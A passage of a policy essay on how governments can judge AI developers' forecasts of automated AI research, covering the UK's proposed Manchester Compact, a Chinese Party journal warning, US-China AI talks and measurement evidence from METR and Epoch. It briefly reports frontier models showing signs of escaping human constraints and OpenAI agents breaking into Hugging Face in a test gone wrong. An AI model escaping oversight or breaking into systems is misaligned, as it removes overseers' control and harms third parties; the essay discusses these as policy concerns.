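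Burnham gave no date, but he said the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the heads of AI companies had persuaded him. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier. He also had AISI publish its briefing letter to him, so people could examine part of his evidence the same day, whereas the European Commission had taken about three months to explain the source of von der Leyen's forecast.

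AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote in a letter that there were "no known methods for ensuring" that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They also knew of no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reported the letter alongside figures on how far companies already use AI to build AI. OpenAI, for example, valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. This is OpenAI's own figure, and it does not measure how much research the agents did.

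### The Manchester Compact

Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four parts:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
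- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from people who would misuse it.

The first part is the hardest to deliver, since AISI had just told Burnham that nobody knows how to make a model reliably do what its developers want. Companies could carry on much as before if governments treated this part as an aim, but if governments made it a condition, companies might have to stop building more capable models until someone found a method. Burnham did not ask them to stop.

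Burnham's central principle, that humans must always retain control, also allows full automation. A company could let AI do all of its research while its staff kept the power to inspect and stop the work. The staff would really be in control only if they understood the research well enough to know when to stop it. The four parts do not settle this, but AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and could define control in those details.

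The parts on disclosure and outside checks could reveal more about how close automated research is. Openness about risks could include telling governments how much of a company's research AI does without human review, which is roughly what the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have American developers report. The last part is more an aspiration than a requirement.

The G20 works by consensus, and its agreements are not legally binding. Trump told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But Burnham was asking for little that Trump had rejected. The September accord already committed six American companies to internal controls and outside auditors. Trump could probably sign a compact with the same commitments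 in general terms, but the more precisely Britain defined the duties, the more they would look like the regulation he opposed.

### Principles before a British law

A parliamentary committee had called in September for a dedicated AI bill. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Burnham indicated international principles should come first.

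The practical case for this order is that most leading developers do their research in the United States, where British inspectors have no authority, and a company that disliked a British law could keep its newest model out of the country. Britain might also have to rewrite a law passed now once the G20 had agreed its standards. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British law could reach at least one leading developer.

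Waiting for G20 agreement leaves AISI dependent on the companies' goodwill. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report in the Commons, where Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI. Two months later Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with evaluations. Parliament could, without the G20's agreement, pass a short law giving AISI access to any frontier model sold in Britain.

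At home, Burnham announced that he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, meant to pursue the benefits as well as manage the risks. The latest Budget added £500 million to an earlier £200 million. The new money is meant to pay for tests of frontier models, for cyber defences that use AI, and for better protection of councils, hospitals and schools. The Prime Minister's Office does not say how much of this is for testing, so it is hard to compare with the $10 million that Congress had most recently set aside for CAISI.

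The bill Burnham promised to pass would tighten cyber security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. An immediate reason for it was that hackers had just attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, at a speed that suggested they had used AI. Although the bill would help Britain withstand attacks that use existing AI, it would not give ministers a way to find out whether a company was handing its research over to AI.

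### An "intelligence explosion" in the Party's journal

Two weeks before Burnham spoke, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published a similar warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals at odds with what people expected and could even threaten human survival.

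Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported Sheehan's view along with some reasons for caution. One is the translation, since some Chinese readers take the phrase 智能爆发 more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", which could just mean a period of very rapid progress.

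The rest of the essay gives some support to the stronger reading. Qing Yuan described AI as able to improve through its own iterations, and wrote that advanced agents already showed signs of "continuous self-evolution" and that traditional tests therefore could not predict the limits of their abilities. But "self-evolution" could also describe an agent that learns from experience while people use it, rather than an AI system that designs its successor. The essay never mentions AI doing AI research, and it gives no date.

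The warning about human survival is a single sentence at the end of a paragraph that also covers deepfakes, attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan wanted red lines, along with systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI always stays under human control. Qing Yuan also wanted to leave industry room to experiment, and did not call for a slowdown.

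The essay also makes a diplomatic case for China. Without naming the United States, Qing Yuan criticised "individual countries" for repeated export controls and for forming small clubs outside the United Nations. If the dangers of AI cross every border, as the essay argues, then countries that cut China off from chips and rule-making look reckless. The argument suits Beijing, so the essay is weaker evidence of alarm about AI than if Qing Yuan had recommended something against China's interests.

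#### What the essay shows about Chinese policy

A journal of this standing probably would not print a warning that the leadership considered unacceptable. Its website ran the same passage again on 27 November, as an extract titled *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the editors apparently still stood by it. Chinese officials and researchers who worry about losing control of AI can now cite the Party's own journal. But the essay does not set policy, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a sign that policy has changed.

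Other signs from Beijing in the same months were mixed. In mid-September, after a week of warnings from Silicon Valley that AI could destroy humanity, China rejected what it saw as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Chinese policymakers largely saw AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). By early October, however, Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) noted that Beijing had released an AI safety framework warning of a possible "self-accelerating trend" in AI. This warning is closer to the American developers' forecasts than anything in Trump's accord.

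China's economic planning agency promised on 3 November to speed up AI legislation and to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Such standards could apply even while a company is still training a model or using it only for research. But the promise will mean little for automated research unless the standards require developers to measure it.

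Chinese companies meanwhile kept developing frontier AI models. In the Chinese commentary *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, Zhou (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, ranked fourth among 189 models rated by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. DeepSeek and Zhipu also had strong new models. All three companies let anyone download these models, so a regulator who later found one dangerous could not recall it.

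Some leaders of Chinese AI companies talk openly about recursive self-improvement. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". These statements are better evidence that Chinese developers are pursuing automated research than anything the US-China commission offered in 2024, when it claimed that China was racing to AGI. They are evidence of companies' ambitions, not of a state crash programme. They also suggest that the warning in the Party's journal was about something Chinese companies were trying to build.

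### What the United Nations could do

Qing Yuan considered the United Nations the most authoritative and representative place to govern AI, but conceded that it was struggling to coordinate the many forums discussing the subject. Talks on a single global technical standard often take years.

UN member states held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in early July 2026, where Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global mechanism to ensure that AI benefits humanity. In *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系*, a report for China's state news agency, Zhang (2026) described broad agreement among governments, companies and academics on adaptable rules, technical cooperation, human rights and narrowing the digital divide. Zhang did not mention automated research among the topics.

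These priorities make sense for an organisation of more than 190 countries, most of which have no frontier developer. Qing Yuan cited a World Bank count showing that a few developed countries hold 87% of large AI models. Many governments therefore care more about getting access to AI than about how fast a laboratory in California can build the next model. They still have a legitimate interest in that laboratory's work, because they may suffer if it loses control of the model, but they have very little influence over what it does.

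The UN General Assembly can recommend measures to its members but cannot force a company or a country to disclose anything. The Security Council can impose binding measures, but the United States and China can each veto them. The UN can help governments agree on common terms and, through its scientific panel, common evidence, but any limit on automated research would have to start with the United States and China.

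### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on AI at a summit in Washington in late September, but their governments gave it different names. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the two leaders had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Trump's new usage, the term includes ordinary AI. China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

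ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both announcements. Each government promised to exchange views on "risks and benefits", next in November, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions automated research. The subject would fit under "risks" if one side raised it, but the discussion could be awkward for both. American officials would have to discuss their companies' private work, and Chinese officials might be asked about Zhipu.

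The incident channel has a clearer use. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Washington could have used the channel to explain that the break-in was a test gone wrong, not an American attack. But the two governments would use it only after an incident, so they would learn little from it about automated research.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Burnham proposed nearly the same principle eleven days later. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the only specific one, an agreement that humans should always be involved in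 military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That rule would not carry over easily to automated research, because a soldier who approves a strike is easier to identify than a researcher who actually directs an AI's work.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that the United States had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before they met. Tighter controls might give American companies more time, but they could also make China less willing to reveal what its developers are doing.

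Experts disagree about where the talks should go next. Qing Yuan wanted to build trust by starting with subjects that are not sensitive, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Scott Singer, also of the Carnegie Endowment, accepted that the two countries could not yet agree on AI's most serious risks, and thought a grand bargain might be too ambitious. But Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, also warned that settling only what both sides can accept today could leave them with rules that soon become obsolete. His concern applies especially to automated research, because cooperation on flood warnings might take years to build enough trust to discuss it.

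Thorbecke argued that the two countries should slow the race and let their companies and researchers share safety information directly. The companies and researchers are the ones who know how much of the research is being done by AI, but they would have to tell their rivals.

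## How much a developer's forecast should count

AI developers know more than any government about how much of their research AI is doing, and they have a stake in what governments believe about it. Officials can't simply take the developers' forecasts on trust, but they shouldn't ignore them either, because only the developers' staff have worked with the unreleased models.

### Motives in both directions

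A company that says automated research is close can raise money at a higher valuation, attract ambitious researchers, and advise officials who expect a breakthrough on what the rules should be. In January 2026 Richard Socher, the head of You.com, was raising hundreds of millions of dollars for a start-up focused on recursive self-improvement. The deal could have valued it at around $4 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Axios. CSET's researchers warned that companies may share information selectively to support a story that attracts investment.

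The same forecast can also hurt the company. Plaintiffs can use it to show that the company foresaw a danger, legislators can use it to justify regulation, and it may frighten the public. IFP cites a Gallup poll in which a large majority of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. Much of that opposition probably has little to do with automated research, but a company that needs permits for data centres has reason not to add to it.

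Anthropic, which has made some of the boldest forecasts, has also published reassuring claims that outsiders questioned. In a February 2026 report, it argued that the risk from automated R&D was very low. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported this claim, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded to show much about risk. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version that METR read. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

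Anthropic's interests push its statements in different directions, so an official can't correct for them by discounting everything the company says by the same amount. None of this shows that Anthropic was dishonest, since a bold forecast about 2028 is compatible with a cautious estimate for 2026.

### What a statement is worth

Under Bayes's rule, how much a piece of evidence should change a belief depends on how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true, compared with if it were false.

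Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a company will automate its research within two years, and the company then announces that it will. If the company were on course to succeed, it would make this announcement 90% of the time. If it were not, it would still make it 60% of the time, because it gains from being believed. The official's new estimate should be:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

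So the announcement adds only seven percentage points. Now suppose the company makes a different statement, one it would make 50% of the time if the forecast were true and only 10% of the time if it were false:

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.10 / 0.18 ≈ 56%

All these numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often developers make such statements when they are wrong. A statement's weight as evidence depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, which is 1.5 for the announcement and 5 for the other statement. An executive who sounds more certain does not raise the ratio if executives sound certain whether or not they are right. The same applies to reassurance, because a company that fears regulation will call the risk low whether or not it is.

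A company's statement is stronger evidence if it goes against the company's interests or if someone could show it to be false. OpenAI's disclosure that people had intervened in more than half of its agents' longer successful tasks is a fairly good example, because it made the agents look less impressive.

Agreement among several companies is also weaker evidence than it seems. Three independent announcements, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the official's estimate from 20% to about 46%. But the companies compete for the same investors and staff and read each other's forecasts, so the second and third announcements add much less than they would if they were independent. A politician who repeats the forecast without checking it, as von der Leyen seems to have done, adds no evidence.

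The lack of an announcement is also evidence, and with the first set of numbers it would lower the official's estimate to about 6%. This inference holds only if the company has no reason to hide its progress. A company that wanted to keep a powerful model to itself might say nothing just as the forecast was coming true.

### The employees' three claims

The Institute for Progress published its report on 6 August 2026, nine days after the employees released *Pacing the Frontier*. The institute divided the employees' case into three claims: that the companies are close to fully automating AI R&D, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace it is a good response. It pointed out that the employees had given no specific justification for any of them.

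IFP found empirical support for the first claim, much of it from Anthropic's own experiments. In one, the company's models were significantly better at speeding up the training of an AI model than people given the same amount of time. Other results, covering eight months, suggested that the models were quickly getting better at the open-ended problems Anthropic's technical staff work on. In a third experiment, the models had to propose and test hypotheses about an unsolved problem in AI safety. They improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days.

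These results are more useful than a bare forecast because they describe what the models did. But Anthropic chose the tasks and reported the results, and two people are a very small comparison group. The safety experiment also had a score that the models could try to raise, whereas researchers often have to decide what is worth measuring.

METR's measurements of task length are more independent than a developer's forecast. IFP used a doubling time of about seven months, which was already out of date. According to Globaia, which compiles data on AI progress, METR's trend since 2023 is a doubling every 129 days. Task length would grow about 7-fold in a year at that rate, compared with about 3.3-fold at the rate IFP used. By April 2026, the best system could complete tasks that take people roughly 17 hours, with a 50% success rate.

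*METR Time Horizons*, a post that puts recent growth in task lengths at ten times a year, says this pace may not last much more than another year if it comes from companies spending more on reinforcement learning. Even if growth then slowed, two years of doubling every three and a half months would leave task lengths about ten times longer than two years at the old rate.

The measurements are also reaching their limit. METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, Understanding AI noted that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

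IFP also cites METR's projection of more than 99% automation by 2032. This projection deserves more weight than a developer's forecast because METR does not sell AI models, but it still assumes that current trends continue. It supports the companies' claim that AI research is heading toward automation better than it supports their dates, since it reaches near-complete automation about four years after 2028.

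IFP had to rely mostly on qualitative arguments for the claims about risk and pacing. Its researchers assumed that automation would make progress much faster, then asked what could go wrong. An official who doubts the speedup can therefore accept their reasoning about the dangers and still think the dangers are unlikely.

### Has progress already sped up?

In August the two main measures disagreed. Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a new, faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup. Epoch AI had already found that the best scores on its index, which combines results from many benchmarks, began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models. Its August finding was therefore that progress was fast but had not sped up again. In an earlier analysis, it also cautioned that progress may have sped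 up less on tasks whose results are hard to check.

Epoch's finding deserved some weight, because its index would probably have shown a large change. In tests on simulated data, Epoch could reliably detect a twofold speedup within two to three months. The two indices may differ because they measure different things. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics drives more of the progress at the top of Epoch's. He would watch Anthropic's more closely, since coding agents matter more for automating AI research. His preference is reasonable, but it means relying on an index run by the company under examination.

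METR's November assessment gave outsiders a better look at Anthropic's index because it included unreleased models. Scores had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year since, according to Globaia. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. When it added other companies' models, it found a smaller speedup of 1.4 times, which it was less sure how to interpret. That figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was partly catching up after falling behind in 2025, but it may be too low if the other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks.

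Epoch's index has also changed since August, with Claude Fable 5.2 scoring 174 in November. Epoch sets GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150, so leading models gained 24 points in about 15 months, compared with 28 in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. This comparison does not establish a new speedup, because it uses only three models and part of the earlier period came before the 2024 acceleration, but the August finding is no longer enough to determine whether there has been one.

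Epoch also tested AI on its own staff's work, including planning research projects. In the October round, the leading models met about 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The researchers explained that ordinary benchmarks can make AI look more capable than it is at real jobs because they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models for them.

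*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to pick out the most important findings. Epoch does not train frontier models, but AI developers need these skills too. The result is evidence that full automation had not arrived, but it is weak evidence of how much AI was already helping.

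### Why automating tasks is not the same as speed

Amdahl's law also covers work that AI speeds up without making it instant. If AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times faster, the whole goes faster by:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If automation makes 50% of the work ten times faster, the overall speedup is only about 1.8 times. It rises to about 5.3 times if 90% of the work is automated, and to about 9.2 times even at the 99% METR projects.

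The formula helps explain why two estimates of the speedup at Anthropic differ so much. Brinsa reports that staff, in informal Slack polls, said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October. METR estimated that the company was improving its models only about twice as fast as before. Both could be right, because if 55% of the work went 12 times faster and the rest did not speed up, the whole would go about twice as fast. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and it may not produce anything useful.

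People can also do more work without producing much more of value. METR (2026) distinguished between the two in a survey of AI use because AI encourages people to do extra tasks that it can finish quickly but that were not worth doing before. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked for similar precision about Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure, including the survey question and how long people spent answering it.

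Thomas Kwa of METR drew a stronger conclusion from Anthropic's report that each contributor was merging eight times as much code. He argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had plausibly more than doubled what an individual researcher achieved. His critics replied that people might be testing many more ideas without finding good ones more often. Some of his colleagues at METR also disagreed with him.

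Nobody outside the companies knows what value of *f* to use. In September Anthropic published an index covering 378 kinds of task in making its models. According to Globaia, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from 1% in March, and none of it was fully automated. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task after a high-level request and a person approved the result. The share cannot go directly into the formula, because it does not show how much faster each task became.

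The formula also assumes that the list of tasks stays the same. CSET's researchers describe an "expanding pie", in which people keep finding new work that AI cannot yet do. Alternatively, AI could learn to do the remaining tasks, so that each improvement speeds up the next. Or AI could automate nearly everything and progress could still slow down, because further improvements become too hard to find.

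Current data fit more than one of these possibilities. In November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put METR's findings into its own model and estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. All six authors expected an AI that matches the best human researchers to arrive in 2027. But another group, Scheme, pointed out that a one-time jump would fit METR's data just as well. If the present pace holds, progress in 2027 will equal roughly two years at the old rate. If each gain speeds up the next, it will equal four to five years, according to the AI Futures Project's model.

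CSET's researchers had warned in January that new evidence might not settle this dispute in advance. Someone who expects fast progress can treat each obstacle as temporary, while someone who expects slow progress can say AI has so far automated only the easy tasks.

### What a government could do without knowing

A government can act on a forecast without deciding whether it is true. Suppose a measure would prevent the harm expected if the forecast came true, and costs a tenth as much as that harm. The measure is worth taking if the forecast has more than a 10% chance of coming true, so it is justified whether an official puts that chance at 20% or 27%. If the measure costs half as much as the harm, the chance must be above 50%, so the measure is justified at an estimate of 56% but not at 27%. A forecast from a developer with a stake in the matter can therefore be enough to justify cheap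 preparation, but a long pause in AI development needs much better evidence.

#### Waiting for proof

Waiting for proof avoids unnecessary rules, but the proof could come too late. CSET ranks research tasks from engineering and running experiments up to proposing ideas and directing whole research programmes. Its researchers knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and they thought there might be little data on such work until shortly before full automation. The acceleration could also happen in secret. Even with unusually good access, METR published its estimate in November 2026, about a year after the speedup it measured had begun.

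#### Measures that are useful either way

IFP recommends steps that would be cheap or beneficial even if automated research never became dangerous. It says these steps should also target only serious and irreversible harm, let people keep adopting existing AI, and avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that others could easily misuse. Its 23 proposals include better defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. IFP also wants research into ways for countries to verify each other's use of AI, such as power meters that could help show whether a data centre is training a model or running one.

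CSET's researchers also favoured low-regret preparation. Saif Khan helped write both reports, however, so their agreement is not fully independent.

This approach may leave out the measures that would matter most if the forecasts were right. Stronger cyber defences would help in almost any future, but they would not keep a company in control of research that its staff no longer understood. CSET conceded that finding policies sufficient for the most extreme risks would take further work. People also disagree about which measures have few drawbacks. IFP's list includes tighter controls on chip exports, which reduce American companies' sales and could make China less willing to cooperate.

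#### Thresholds set in advance

IFP proposes an "if-then" rule for pacing. The government would identify the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move researchers and computing power towards safety, society's defences or new uses of existing AI. IFP's examples include an AI system finding an efficient way to break widely used encryption, and models improving faster than a set rate. A sceptic could accept such a rule because they expect no company to cross a threshold.

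Someone still has to decide when a company has crossed a threshold. Even with unusual access, METR could conclude only that it was plausible that Anthropic's July models had passed the company's early-warning threshold, and its estimates of the speedup varied widely with the method of analysis. A threshold would be of little use if the company also chose the method.

#### Requiring internal data

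CSET's researchers listed indicators that would help and marked several as both especially valuable and feasible to collect. These included the length of tasks AI can complete, measurements of how fast a company's research is advancing, and the impressions of the company's researchers. Information about the size and sophistication of the tasks companies give to AI would be just as valuable but harder to collect. Unlike benchmarks, figures from inside a company reflect real use, but some may not change until automation is well advanced.

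The United States has demanded this kind of information from frontier developers before. In January 2024 it used the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry for national defence, to collect the information privately. Officials proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never completed it.

Compulsory reporting could make companies less forthcoming. Some of CSET's participants with government experience said developers already shared information willingly in informal conversations. Under a strict law, company lawyers might decide what to tell officials. The required figures could also become outdated. IFP also opposes a legal duty to publish research metrics. It wants companies to release them voluntarily, and would limit compulsory disclosure to matters such as risk management and incidents.

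IFP's own argument seems to support going further, because IFP considers the commercial concerns manageable and thinks the public interest in companies' automation of research outweighs them. Voluntary access also has limits. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic and held about 15 interviews with staff, but the company could refuse individual requests. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. The resulting estimate covers only one developer.

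A short list of confidential figures, which an agency could update and auditors could check, would avoid many of the problems CSET identified. It would also make the other approaches more practical, because officials would have better evidence to wait for and could tell when a company had crossed a threshold. Officials would learn far more from these figures than from a company's forecasts, because a company would be much less likely to give auditors a false figure than to make an optimistic forecast.
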